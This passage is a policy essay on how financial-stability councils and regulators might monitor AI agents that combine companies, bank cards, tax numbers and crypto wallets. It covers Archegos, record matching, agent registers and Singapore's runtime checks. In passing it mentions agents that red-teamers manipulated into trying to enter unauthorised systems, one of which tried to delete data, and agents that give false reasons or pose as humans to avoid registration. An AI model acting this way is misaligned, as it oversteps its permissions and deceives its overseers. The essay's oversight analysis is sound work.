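In July 2014 the SEC, under a new chair, adopted the moving price for funds that sold to institutions and held private debt. It also let funds that ran short of cash charge a fee for withdrawals or suspend them. The council never needed to finalize its recommendation.

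The 2014 rules didn't stop the next run. In two weeks of March 2020, investors withdrew about 30% of the money in the institutional funds open to the public, and the Fed had to step in again. Some investors seem to have left because they feared that their fund was about to suspend withdrawals, a power the rules had introduced. The SEC abolished the suspensions in 2023.

The council got a deadlocked agency to act in under two years, which is a real achievement. But it had two advantages that a council overseeing assembled AI capabilities would not have today. Everyone already agreed which agency was responsible, and a run of the kind the reform was meant to prevent had happened only four years earlier.

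The council's October 2022 report on crypto is a closer precedent. The council warned that a crypto group might have parts under several regulators, none of whom could see the risks across the whole business, and it asked Congress to let regulators examine all of a group's affiliates. Five weeks later the exchange FTX collapsed. Customers' money had gone to an affiliated trading firm, Alameda Research. The council had described the right kind of problem, but the most it could do was report to Congress, which did not have time to pass a law before the collapse.

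### Three changes of approach

The council's first guidance, in 2012, focused on individual companies. Its members have since replaced that guidance twice and proposed a third replacement, each time after a change of president. The main dispute is whether to look first at risky activities or at risky firms, which is a practical version of the debate over whether to regulate by function or by institution.

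| | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance | March 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What comes first | Activities; a company only if that fails | Either | As in 2019 |
| Must benefits justify costs? | Yes | No | Yes, counting effects on economic growth |
| Must the council judge how likely the company is to get into trouble? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What counts as a threat | Severe damage to the broader economy | Substantial harm to the financial system's ability to support the economy | As in 2019 |
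| New chance to avoid designation | None | None | The company or its regulators can fix the problem first, usually within 180 days |

The council voted unanimously to propose the 2026 version of its guidance. In the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations*, Secretary Scott Bessent says the council should start with risks across markets "rather than single out individual firms". The law firm Debevoise, in *Back to the Future* (2026), expects the proposal to make the path to designation longer and narrower.

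The proposal does not appear to be final, so the 2023 guidance still seems to be in force. In July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), staff told members about the public comments and the council was still working on the text. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), which reproduces the Treasury's account of the September meeting, mentions votes on the budget and the minutes but none on designation.

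The proposal would require council staff looking for risky activities to consider the links between products, activities, regulations and practices, as well as between firms. This requirement would suit assembled capabilities rather well. Someone applying it to AI agents might ask how a company, a card and a wallet work together.

The council would next write to the responsible regulator, describe the risk and ask what the agency planned to do about it. This step is poorly suited to a combination of a state company, an EIN, a card and a self-custodied wallet, because no single regulator is responsible for it. Each agency could truthfully reply that its own part looked normal. The council could then ask Congress for a law, as it did for crypto.

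The proposal would also have the council treat burdensome regulation as a possible risk to financial stability, because regulation can slow economic growth. This has some basis, since a stagnant economy makes debts harder to repay. But a council that has to treat new paperwork as a possible risk will probably be slow to recommend a register of agents.

### Weak by design, or rightly restrained?

One argument that the council is too weak is that its members have reason to avoid criticizing each other. Each runs an agency with its own law and budget, and a member who recommends stricter rules for another agency is publicly criticizing a colleague who will vote on recommendations about the member's own agency the next year. GAO concluded in 2016 that the council's powers didn't match its mission, because it could respond to many risks only with nonbinding recommendations. GAO suggested that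 Congress consider changing the law, but Congress has not done so.

In a 2019 article, the law professors Jeremy Kress, Patricia McCoy and Daniel Schwarcz applied this argument to the activities-first approach. They thought activity-based rules could supplement designation but not replace it. Such a rule usually needs several agencies to act together, and the council was created because agencies often fail to do so. An activity-based rule may also miss how a firm's different businesses make one another riskier, as the BIS economists argued about technology groups.

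Defenders of restraint point out that designation is a drastic step, because the company takes on a second regulator and higher costs while its undesignated competitors sell the same products without either. In 2017, Republican staff on the House Financial Services Committee reported that the council had applied its own tests inconsistently across companies, which fits the first fault in the MetLife ruling. Christina Skinner, the Treasury official who runs the council's work, argues in American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* that starting with activities uses the member agencies' expertise and gives nonbanks certainty.

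None of the four companies has failed since losing its designation. That slightly favours the defenders but isn't conclusive, because large insurers seldom fail and a decade is a short test. The record of money market funds favours the critics, since the Fed had to rescue them twice in twelve years even though everyone knew about the problem after the first rescue.

In 2023, the council removed the cost-benefit test and the need to judge how likely distress was, and its chair wanted the power to be usable. It still designated no one before the administration changed in January 2025, which may be the most telling evidence in its record. The guidance was evidently not the only obstacle. Each case also takes a small staff a long time to prepare and may end in a lawsuit. For fiscal year 2027, the council approved $9.3 million for its own office and the insurance expert's, excluding its separate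 research office. That is a modest sum for watching the whole US financial system, though member agencies also lend staff.

Both sides mostly argue about what the council should do after it finds a dangerous firm. For AI agents, finding the danger is the bigger problem, and the council has done this better than its reputation suggests. It described the gap in crypto regulation before FTX failed, and the British committee examined the pension funds' problem four years before it became a crisis. Councils seem reasonably good at noticing risks that cross several regulators when the risks are financial and the members understand them.

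### What the councils are doing about AI

The US council now has an AI working group. The council and the Treasury have also held four roundtables with banks, technology firms and regulators, the first in March 2026. The Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* lists their subjects as financial institutions' AI strategy and governance, ways to get value from AI, cybersecurity and risk management, and AI's implications for financial stability. Nearly all of this work concerns how banks and similar firms use AI.

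The council's discussion of AI at its March meeting was about money. According to the minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2026), staff estimated that AI investment had added 0.3 percentage points to US economic growth in 2025. A committee of staff from the member agencies recommended watching how much the large cloud companies borrow to build data centres, including debts that may not be fully visible in their accounts. This is traditional systemic-risk work and worth doing, since hidden debts were a large part of the trouble in 2008, but it does not address what an AI agent can do with a bank account.

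Of the topics discussed at the meetings, fraud comes closest to AI agents. In March staff reported that 21% of US adults had experienced financial fraud or scams in 2024, with a median loss of about $500, and in September they discussed what the member agencies were doing about it. If AI agents begin to run scams through companies and wallets, this work might well detect some of them. The published accounts of the meetings are short and may leave things out, but none mentions an agent as a bank's customer or as the operator of a company.

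Some senators have wanted the council to do more. A December 2023 bill by Mark Warner and John Kennedy would have required the council to coordinate regulators' response to AI threats to the markets and look for gaps in their rules, but it didn't pass. A newer Senate bill, S. 5358, dates from August 2026 and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

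The FSB has produced the most detailed document, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which lists 12 voluntary practices for financial institutions. It consulted on the list in June 2026 and published the final version on 15 October. Four practices concern how a firm's board and managers govern AI, and eight concern how staff choose, test and supervise particular systems. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the final text has more on agents, documentation and outside suppliers than the consultation version.

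The FSB's staff clearly understand AI agents. The consultation warns that an agent may take hundreds of steps and go wrong at any of them, and that several agents may interact in ways nobody foresaw. The final report describes a life insurer whose testers manipulated agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use; one agent tried to delete data files.

But these are the insurer's own agents. The practices cover how a bank can control the AI it has adopted, and cover agents that arrive as customers in much less detail. The outsiders they describe are mainly criminals who use AI to attack the bank or fake an identity. The law firm Orrick (2026) says the FSB didn't write the practices to address the risks of the most advanced models, although some of the practices would help firms respond to those risks.

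One of the consultation's examples, a digital bank's fraud check, could also help with agents from outside. The bank compares the faces and backgrounds in the photos customers take to prove their identity. If photos for many accounts show the same wall or room, one person may control them all. The check might reveal someone quietly opening accounts for thirty agent-run companies, provided they all use the same bank. If the accounts were spread across thirty banks, each bank would see only one photo, which would look ordinary.

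The advocacy group Better Markets, which favours stricter financial regulation, made this point more generally in its *Response to Consultation*. It argued that some risks come from how AI systems at different institutions interact, and that no single firm can see them from inside. It wants supervisors to monitor the whole sector, and cites a crypto crash in October 2025 in which automated selling forced about $19.3 billion of positions to close. Better Markets is mainly worried about many firms' systems selling at once, rather than an agent that collects a company and a wallet. Its argument applies to both dangers and seems right, because even a thorough list of good practices for each bank gives no one the job of combining the banks' observations.

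The FSB's later statements extend further beyond financial firms. In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, the group of large economies that set up the board. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reports that he called cyberattacks using the most advanced AI the financial system's top concern and asked firms to prepare for attacks that disrupt several of them at once. In the board's summary of his October letter, reproduced by Basar (2026) in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*, the FSB promises further work on AI adoption and on the risks of stablecoins that circulate in many countries.

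At the FSB's November meeting, members discussed possible new work on AI and fraud and agreed that advanced models had made the financial system riskier, according to 日本時事新聞. AI, stablecoins and nonbank finance are among the priorities for 2027, and the detailed plan is due early that year. The FSB appears from public accounts to be treating these as separate subjects, although an AI agent that pays in stablecoins through a lightly regulated firm would involve all three.

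In Britain, the Financial Policy Committee's 2025 paper on AI covered four risks: banks' use of AI in important decisions, its use in trading, dependence on a few AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. The councils as a group therefore cover financial firms' own AI and outside attacks on those firms. They have done little so far about AI agents that use the financial system lawfully, as paying customers, for purposes unrelated to finance. The individual authorities in Singapore and London are ahead of the councils on this, as both are already working on how a bank can tell whose agent it is dealing with.

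### Which of the four domains have a seat

The US council's membership partly explains this. Its seats went to the agencies that regulated finance in 2010, but the parts of an AI agent are spread across a wider set of regulators.

| Domain | Voting seat | Indirect link |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto | Partly: the SEC, the commodities regulator and the bank regulators each cover some crypto firms | FinCEN, through the Treasury secretary; state licensing, through the non-voting state bank regulator |
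| Cards | None for Visa or Mastercard | The regulators of the banks that issue cards and serve merchants; the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau |
| Tax | None for the IRS | The Treasury secretary, whose department includes the IRS |
| Company registration | None | None; the three state members regulate banks, insurers and securities, and don't register companies |

On a generous count, two of the four domains have some representation of their own, one is represented only through the Treasury secretary, and one has none. The secretary is the most interesting link because the Treasury holds the suspicious activity reports, the EIN applications and whatever is left of the ownership database.

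In practice the link is weaker than it looks. Bank regulators can already search FinCEN's reports, so a seat for FinCEN would add expertise more than data. The IRS could add much more, but section 6103 lets Treasury staff use its records for running the tax system, not for general searches. For a time from August 2025, Bessent was acting head of the IRS as well as Treasury secretary and chair of the council, but even then he couldn't lawfully have shared a batch of EIN applications with its other members.

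Secrecy is less of an obstacle with state registries. The council already invites officials from outside its membership, and its March meeting included guests from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and associations of state regulators. For the next meeting, current law would allow Bessent to invite Delaware's Secretary of State, who has already co-written a proposal for companies run by AI agents.

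## Joining records across agencies

Even if every relevant office had a seat on the council, its members would still have to combine what each knew. In March 2021 several of the world's largest banks failed to do this for a single client and together lost more than $10 billion.

### Archegos

Archegos Capital Management invested Bill Hwang's fortune. Because it managed only family money, it didn't have to file the reports that US hedge funds send to regulators. It bet heavily on a few shares through total return swaps. In such a swap, a bank usually buys the shares, passes the gains or losses on to its client, and holds a deposit from the client, known as margin. The client gets most of what an owner would get without appearing on the share register. US investors must disclose a stake of more than 5% in a company, but swaps didn't count towards that threshold.

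Archegos made similar bets through several banks. ESMA's *Leverage and derivatives* (2022), a study by the EU's securities regulator, explains that neither the banks nor the regulators knew the total. Credit Suisse had about $20 billion of the positions in early March. Archegos told its banks on a joint call on 25 March that the total was $120 billion, against $9 billion to $10 billion of its own money, according to Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which outside lawyers prepared for the bank's board. Archegos defaulted the next day. Hedgeweek's *Hwang sentenced to 18 years for Archegos collapse* puts the peak at $160 billion, presumably from before that week's fall in prices.

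The total mattered because one bank can sell a client's shares gradually, but several banks selling the same shares at once will push the price down. On 26 March two of the shares fell by more than 27%, and the banks that were slower to sell lost the most. Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion, Nomura $2.9 billion, Morgan Stanley and UBS $0.9 billion each, and Mitsubishi UFJ $0.3 billion.

EU regulators had records that could have warned them about Archegos before it defaulted. EU rules require banks to report every derivative trade, and ESMA later added up Archegos's trades with eight EU firms. The positions had grown by about 365% between mid-January and mid-March, and five shares made up 80% of the bets on rising prices. ESMA could see this even though British banks had stopped reporting to the EU after Brexit, but it published its analysis more than a year after the default. US regulators couldn't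 have added up the positions in time, because their reporting rule for such swaps took effect only in November 2021.

Credit Suisse already knew enough to protect itself from the Archegos losses without a joint database. In August 2020 its estimate of what it could lose if Archegos defaulted was more than 25 times the limit it had set. Managers agreed to switch a related stress test to a milder scenario. In February 2021 an analyst worried that other banks held the same positions, and in March the bank still paid Archegos $2.4 billion of spare margin in just over a week. Credit Suisse blames its staff for not acting on the information they had. The other banks might have made better use of a complete record.

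The banks could not have relied on asking Archegos about its portfolio. The US Department of Justice's *Founder and Head of Archegos Capital Management Bill Hwang Sentenced* describes how Hwang and others repeatedly lied to them about it. An AI agent operator with something to hide would have the same reason to lie, so it is better to compare records that different organisations made independently.

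### How two weak tests can make a useful one

Suppose AI agents run 10 million accounts, and 100 of those accounts are dangerous. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Each of several agencies has a test that flags 60% of the dangerous accounts and 1% of the rest.

One agency's test finds 60 of the dangerous accounts. It also flags 1% of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, which is about 100,000 false alarms. If an investigator needs two hours for each, the work would occupy about 100 people for a year.

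Now suppose investigators look only at accounts that two agencies have flagged, and that the tests err independently. The chance that both agencies flag a dangerous account is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so investigators find 36 of them. The chance that both flag a harmless account is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, so there are about 1,000 false alarms, few enough for one person to check in a year.

| Accounts that investigators check | Dangerous accounts found | False alarms | Chance that a flagged account is dangerous |
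|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by one agency's test | 60 | About 100,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Flagged by both of two agencies | 36 | About 1,000 | 1 in 29 |
| Flagged by at least two of three agencies | 65 | About 3,000 | 1 in 47 |
| Flagged by all three agencies | 22 | About 10 | 2 in 3 |

Requiring both agencies to flag an account misses 64 of the 100 dangerous accounts, which is a serious drawback if any one of them could do great harm. Adding a third agency and requiring flags from at least two of the three catches more of the dangerous accounts than a single test does, with only 3% as many false alarms.

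All of this requires the agencies to be able to tell when they have flagged the same account. The bank records an account number, the IRS an EIN, and the blockchain an address. If the agencies can link only half of the accounts, the 36 falls to 18. It would probably fall further, because dangerous operators have the most reason to make their accounts hard to link.

The result also depends on the tests making different mistakes. Suppose both tests tend to flag companies that are new, have no staff and do all their business online. A harmless company flagged by one test might then have a 20% chance of being flagged by the other, instead of 1%, and together the tests would give 20,000 false alarms. They would probably also agree more often about the dangerous accounts. If they found 48 of them, about 1 in 400 accounts flagged by both tests would be dangerous. An agency that looks at how a company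 spends its money would therefore add more than a second agency that looks at its formation papers.

### The legal entity identifier

Financial authorities have already tried to create a shared identifier. When Lehman Brothers failed, it consisted of nearly 3,000 legal entities, and other firms struggled to work out which of those entities owed money to whom. The G20 asked the FSB to find a solution, and the first legal entity identifiers (LEIs) appeared in 2012. An LEI is a 20-character code for a company or other organisation. An approved issuer checks the applicant's details against official registers, and anyone can look up those details for free.

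LEIs spread because regulators made them a condition of trading. Since January 2018, EU investment firms have not been allowed to trade for a corporate client that lacks one. EU derivative reports also use LEIs, which makes it much easier to collect one client's trades from many banks, as ESMA did with Archegos.

LEI coverage is good among companies that trade securities but poor elsewhere. Between two and three million organisations had an LEI by 2025. Only a few hundred thousand were American, whereas about 32 million US companies would have had to report their owners to FinCEN. A small software company that never trades derivatives has little reason to pay a yearly fee for a code. Many holders also stop renewing, so their details go out of date.

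An LEI record names a company's parent company but not its human owner. If one person directly owned thirty companies, each with an agent, their LEIs would look unrelated. The LEI could help agencies match records about the same company, but they would still need the beneficial owner's name or taxpayer number to link the thirty.

### The Office of Financial Research

Congress also created the Office of Financial Research (OFR) to collect data that supervisors had lacked before 2008. The OFR is part of the Treasury and works for the US council. Its director can subpoena financial companies for data the office needs if other agencies don't have it. Fees from the largest financial firms pay for the office.

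The office's best work shows how useful and how slow this kind of data collection can be. Repos were at the centre of the 2008 crisis, but for years no US agency regularly collected data on the largest part of the market, deals that two firms make without a clearing house. In a 2022 pilot, the office found that lenders asked for no haircut on roughly 70% of such deals in US government bonds, so even a small fall in prices would leave those loans without full security. Regular collection began in December 2024, sixteen years after Lehman failed.

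The office's size has depended heavily on who governs. It had about 200 staff in early 2017, and the first Trump administration set out to cut them by about a third. In 2025 Senate Republicans tried to remove much of its funding through a budget bill, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision didn't belong in that bill. Even with secure funding, the office couldn't use its subpoenas, which cover financial companies, to get tax returns or a cloud provider's records.

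Linking records has been hard even within a single market. Automated trading programs are thought to have caused the "flash crash" of May 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices that Tomašev and colleagues cite as a warning about markets of fast AI agents. US regulators needed nearly five months to publish a full explanation, partly because different exchanges and brokers held the records. In 2012 the SEC required the industry to build one database of every order for US shares and options. Brokers didn't finish supplying customer information until 2024, and the system costs more than $200 million a year. A database of agents' companies, taxes, cards and wallets would be much harder to build, because the records have less in common and no single regulator could require everyone to take part.

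### Sharing suspicions instead of databases

Banks and governments have had more success when they share information about particular suspects. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 protects financial firms from lawsuits when they exchange information about possible money laundering or terrorism. Firms register with FinCEN and choose whether to answer one another's questions. A bank could use the section to ask another about an agent's company that seemed to be moving stolen money. The section probably wouldn't protect a bank that shared information only because it found a combination of lawful accounts alarming. There is also little public evidence of how much crime the section has helped uncover.

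The UK's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce has published more results. Since 2015, police and more than 40 financial firms have used it to discuss live cases. According to the National Crime Agency, which hosts the taskforce, it has supported more than 950 investigations, which led to over 280 arrests and more than £86 million being seized or frozen. The banks also identified over 7,400 suspect accounts. However, £86 million is tiny compared with the over £100 billion that the agency estimates criminals launder through the UK each year, and nobody knows how many of the arrests would have happened without the taskforce. It also works best when police already have a suspect.

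Singapore's COSMIC, which six large banks began using in April 2024, is closer to what is needed to monitor assembled capability. A bank can ask another about a customer only if the customer's behaviour shows enough warning signs from an agreed list. If the signs are stronger, the bank can alert the others without being asked. One of COSMIC's three target areas is the misuse of companies, so it might well link thirty agent-run companies with accounts at several of the six banks. It wouldn't link their wallets or tax records, and it is too new to have much of a track record.

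In Project Hertha, the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England simulated 1.8 million bank accounts and tested whether an AI model with access to payments across all the banks could help each bank find criminals. Banks found 12% more illicit accounts with its help, and 26% more when the criminals used new methods. The gain is modest, perhaps because a payment system only adds more of the kind of data that banks already have. Combining payments with tax and company records might add more, but nobody seems to have tested that for AI agents.

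### Identifying and registering agents

Agencies need an agent identifier to match records about AI agents, and LEIs don't provide one. The foundation that oversees LEIs already offers a digital credential that lets a person prove they act for a company. A similar credential could link an agent to its company, and the company to a verified owner.

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that governments need registers of advanced AI models and autonomous agents because they can't regulate systems they don't know about. She points out that the United States registers cars, pesticides and medical devices but has no register specifically for AI. Under her scheme for models, a developer would tell the government confidentially about a model's size, training data, tests and known risks. The developer wouldn't have to meet any safety standard to register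 the model.

Business customers would also face penalties if they used an unregistered model, much as employers must check that a new employee is allowed to work, so the government would not have to find every offender itself. It could suspend a registration, and customers would then have to stop using the model.

A similar rule for agents would rely less on the operator's honesty, since a cloud company or bank would refuse an agent without a valid registration. But an employer knows that every applicant needs permission to work, whereas a cloud company often can't tell that its customer is an agent. An unregistered agent could pose as a human and skip the check. The company would then have to ask every customer to prove they were human, or apply the rule only to channels built for agents. The second option is much less intrusive, and agents might use those channels if they were faster or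 had higher limits.

Businesses that want reliable banking would probably register their agents, as would large platforms, which have reputations and licences to protect. Thieves wouldn't register, and neither would operators who run downloaded models and make payments between self-custodied wallets. Many hobbyists would also fail to register because they hadn't heard of the rule. A register would therefore miss many dangerous agents, but it would cover ordinary ones well enough to help officials decide what looks unusual.

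### Singapore's checks before an agent acts

Identifying an agent doesn't show whether a particular payment is acceptable. On 3 July 2026 MAS, Singapore's financial regulator, published a white paper, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which proposes a check between an agent's decision and its action. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026) reports that MAS developed the idea with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard, Visa and the stablecoin issuer Circle.

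Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, a law firm's briefing, describes the four components. For an agent that wants to pay a $900 cloud bill, they might work like this:

1. The bank checks that the request comes from an agent in its register.
2. It looks up the rules for that agent, such as a monthly limit, the law and the customer's own instructions.
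3. Software compares the payment with the rules, then lets it through, lets it through but flags it for review, holds it for a human or refuses it.
4. The bank adds the decision to a log that nobody can quietly alter.

The agent must also state what it intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision. Most payment records lack this information about intent. An investigator could later compare the stated reason with what happened, though an agent can give a false reason, or a true one that leaves out the rest of the plan.

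Automatic checks suit agents, which can make thousands of decisions in an instant, as Tomašev and colleagues note. But SAFR is mainly a way for one institution to apply its own rules, and the bank's software wouldn't have information about the agent's wallet or about 29 other companies at other banks.

To monitor assembled capability through SAFR, institutions would have to compare some of the information in their logs. MAS is developing its "know your agent" protocol as part of SAFR's next phase, which could help if every bank used the same identifier for the same agent. Goh reports that MAS will also set up a trial in which agents manage companies' cash and make payments with stablecoins or digital versions of bank deposits. The trial would be a good opportunity to test whether two banks can recognise the same agent without sharing all their records about it.

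None of this is compulsory yet. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR isn't regulatory guidance and doesn't indicate what future guidance will require. MAS told Parliament in August that its broader guidelines on AI risk, which it is still finalising, will cover agents. Singapore's general framework for AI agents is voluntary too. The MP Sylvia Lim asked what would lead the government to make the framework enforceable in high-risk sectors, and the digital ministry, MDDI (2026), published her question with its answer in May.

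The eight companies behind the paper will probably use something like SAFR, because it protects them from expensive mistakes by their own agents. Smaller banks may wait until MAS requires it. An agent that logs in with its owner's password may avoid the check, and no institution would run the check for a payment between two self-custodied wallets.

Singapore’s government announced three AI plans for finance on 18 November, including one to fight financial crime and another to let AI agents pay safely (Chiang, 2026, *S’pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime*). Connecting these two plans would make sense, since criminals can register agents too.

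### Suspicious activity reports from AI companies

The company that runs a model can often see an agent's instructions, so it is well placed to give warnings. *Regulating tech companies like banks* (Wheeler, 2026) proposes that AI providers follow rules modelled on the Bank Secrecy Act. Providers would identify customers who use their models heavily, watch for listed kinds of misuse such as fraud and malware, and send reports to a central agency. Examiners would test whether the monitoring worked.

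Wheeler's best point is that the government should punish inadequate monitoring rather than a single failure to catch misuse. FinCEN fined TD Bank $1.3 billion in 2024 because its whole monitoring programme was inadequate. A similar rule for AI companies would give them a reason to look for misuse before anyone was harmed. California's SB 53 already requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it covers only catastrophic risks and caps fines at $1 million.

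The leading developers already do some of this voluntarily. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. The company banned the accounts, built software to detect similar behaviour and shared technical evidence with the authorities. A legal duty might therefore mainly change what less careful companies do.

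Wheeler's list of misuse wouldn't cover most assembled capabilities, because forming a company and renting servers isn't misuse. A separate trigger might be an agent setting up several companies for one owner, moving money between them and trying to hide the connection. A developer might see all of that, unless the operator used a different developer's model for each step.

Agent platforms such as Meow could also report, and might be a better choice than large AI developers because they have far fewer customers and see most of an agent's facilities together. Meow's partner bank must already report suspicious activity, so Meow could pass on its concerns without a new law. A crypto project with no bank partner would have less reason to cooperate and could move abroad.

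Wheeler accepts that nobody monitors a model that someone runs on their own computer. He doesn't think this is a serious problem, because the most capable open models are so large that most users need a hosting company. But he concedes that the rule would reach only US hosts. This limit matters a lot, because a determined operator can choose a host in another country as easily as an ordinary customer can.

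| Tool | Who would probably take part | Who would probably avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers and registration | Businesses that want bank accounts and cards for their agents; large platforms | Criminals; agents that pass as humans; hobbyists who don't know the rule |
| Checks before a payment | Large banks and card networks | Agents that use their owner's password; self-custodied wallets |
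| Reports by AI developers | Leading US developers | Operators of downloaded models; foreign hosts |
| Reports by agent platforms | Platforms with a bank partner | Offshore or decentralised services |

All four tools would mostly cover people who have little to hide. A bank's identity checks have the same weakness, but they still make crime slower and more expensive. An operator who avoids all four tools also gives up much of what made the combination useful, such as a bank account and a card.

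### Privacy and other costs

A system that joined tax, company, bank and AI records would be a powerful tool for watching ordinary people. An AI agent's logs may include its owner's health questions and private letters as well as the payments the agent makes. Governments also find new uses for data once they have it. In 2025 the IRS agreed to match lists from immigration officials against its tax records, and that August it gave them about 47,000 addresses that people had provided to pay tax. A federal judge later found that this was probably illegal.

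Central databases also leak. In 2020 journalists published stories based on more than 2,000 suspicious activity reports, which a Treasury employee had given to a reporter. An IRS contractor, Charles Littlejohn, leaked the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people, and received a five-year prison sentence in 2024. People with authorised access can misuse it, so better protection against hackers would not have been enough to prevent these leaks.

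One response is to send narrow questions to the organisations that already have the records. The United States does this under section 314(a), a companion to 314(b). Investigators who suspect terrorism or serious money laundering give FinCEN a name, FinCEN sends it to thousands of financial firms, and each firm searches its own accounts and normally replies only if it finds a match. The government learns where the suspect has accounts without receiving everyone else's records. Because the search starts from a name, this method is good for investigating an agent already under suspicion but poor for discovering one.

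A cryptographic technique called *private set intersection* lets agencies search for unknown cases without pooling their data. In the invented example, two agencies each have a list of about 100,000 flagged accounts and want to find the roughly 1,000 on both. Each agency scrambles its list with a secret key and sends it to the other, which scrambles it again with its own key. The order of scrambling doesn't affect the result, so an account on both lists ends up as the same string of characters. The agencies can then find the matches without learning who else is on the other's list.

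Governments have used related methods on real records. In 2015 Estonian researchers linked about ten million tax records with half a million education records to study whether students who worked were less likely to graduate on time. The data stayed encrypted throughout the analysis, and the researchers saw only the statistical results.

These methods still need a shared identifier, and they don't stop an agency from putting the whole population on its list. A law would have to limit the size of the lists, specify who may unmask a match, and require an outside body to check the records of each search. US tax secrecy law would probably stop the IRS from revealing even a match unless Congress created an exception. An exception for a few hundred matches a year would be much easier to defend than one for the tax records themselves.

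More reporting could also make useful reports harder to find. US firms already file over four million suspicious activity reports a year. Banks risk large fines for failing to report but almost no penalty for reporting too much, so they file many reports as a precaution. In a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, investigators followed up on a median of about 4% of reports. That figure probably understates the reports' value, because investigators can search them without telling the bank. But FinCEN, which collects the reports, has only about 300 staff. Requiring AI companies to report every agent that behaves oddly would add mostly noise. Fewer reports, each with a clear trigger and a shared identifier, would be more useful, and examiners could penalise companies that send thousands of worthless ones.

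Finally, lawful users may lose services because a system flags them. In the example, even the accounts that two agencies both flag include about 28 harmless ones for each dangerous one. Closing them all would cost a bank less than investigating them, since most are small customers. Something similar happened to Somali families in the United States in February 2015. Merchants Bank of California, which handled much of the money they sent home, closed the transfer companies' accounts because of the cost and risk of complying with money-laundering rules.

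COSMIC guards against this by requiring a bank to give a customer a chance to explain before dropping them because of information from another bank. The same rule would suit AI agents, because the owner of an unusual but harmless business can often explain it in a few minutes. The rule would also alert some guilty owners to a bank's suspicion, so investigators would need a way to delay the request for an explanation in serious cases.

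## Bodies that could oversee the whole, compared

Matching records across agencies helps only if someone is responsible for doing it, can judge the result and can act on it. Five arrangements might work for AI agents: today's separate regulators with some voluntary cooperation, a council that can demand data, a single lead agency, an industry-funded body under a government supervisor, and officials who supervise AI developers continuously. Most of the active US proposals date from mid-2026, and nearly all concern AI models rather than what an agent acquires once a customer is using it.

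### One company, six tests

The company formed in March can serve as a test case. By June its agent was exchanging stablecoins for dollars and buying computing by card. Suppose the owner has 29 similar companies, each with an account at a different bank, and keeps part of the money in self-custodied wallets. The agents use a leading US developer's model until August, when the owner switches them to a downloaded model on a server abroad. Together the agents are preparing something dangerous, though each payment looks ordinary.

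There are six things to ask about any overseer:

1. Reach: could it connect the crypto, card, tax and company records?
2. Data: could it compel whoever holds those records to hand them over?
3. Skill: could its staff judge what the agents are able to do?
4. Action: could it stop them?
5. Borders: could it follow them abroad in August?
6. Cost: how expensive would it be, and how easily could the AI industry turn it to its own interests, a problem known as *capture*?

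### Voluntary cooperation and the White House accord

Banks report suspicions to FinCEN, companies file papers with the states and the IRS, and nobody has to combine the results. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework in which AI developers would consult the government before releasing a model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) adds that officials got no authority to approve or block a launch. In September, advocates were still asking Trump to publish the framework, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

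Officials have used other powers when they were worried enough. According to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, export controls in June led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. The government can therefore make a model unavailable to everyone, but that would be an extraordinary response to thirty small companies.

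On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (The Hitavada, 2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg describes the layers of oversight as internal risk reviews, followed by outside auditors and evaluators, and then boards that independently review the auditors' reports. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) says the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

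A presidential task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees this work. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the SEC. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent isn't one of its four leaders. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends around 12 February 2027. It asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Only the third seems likely to cover an agent that assembles ordinary services.

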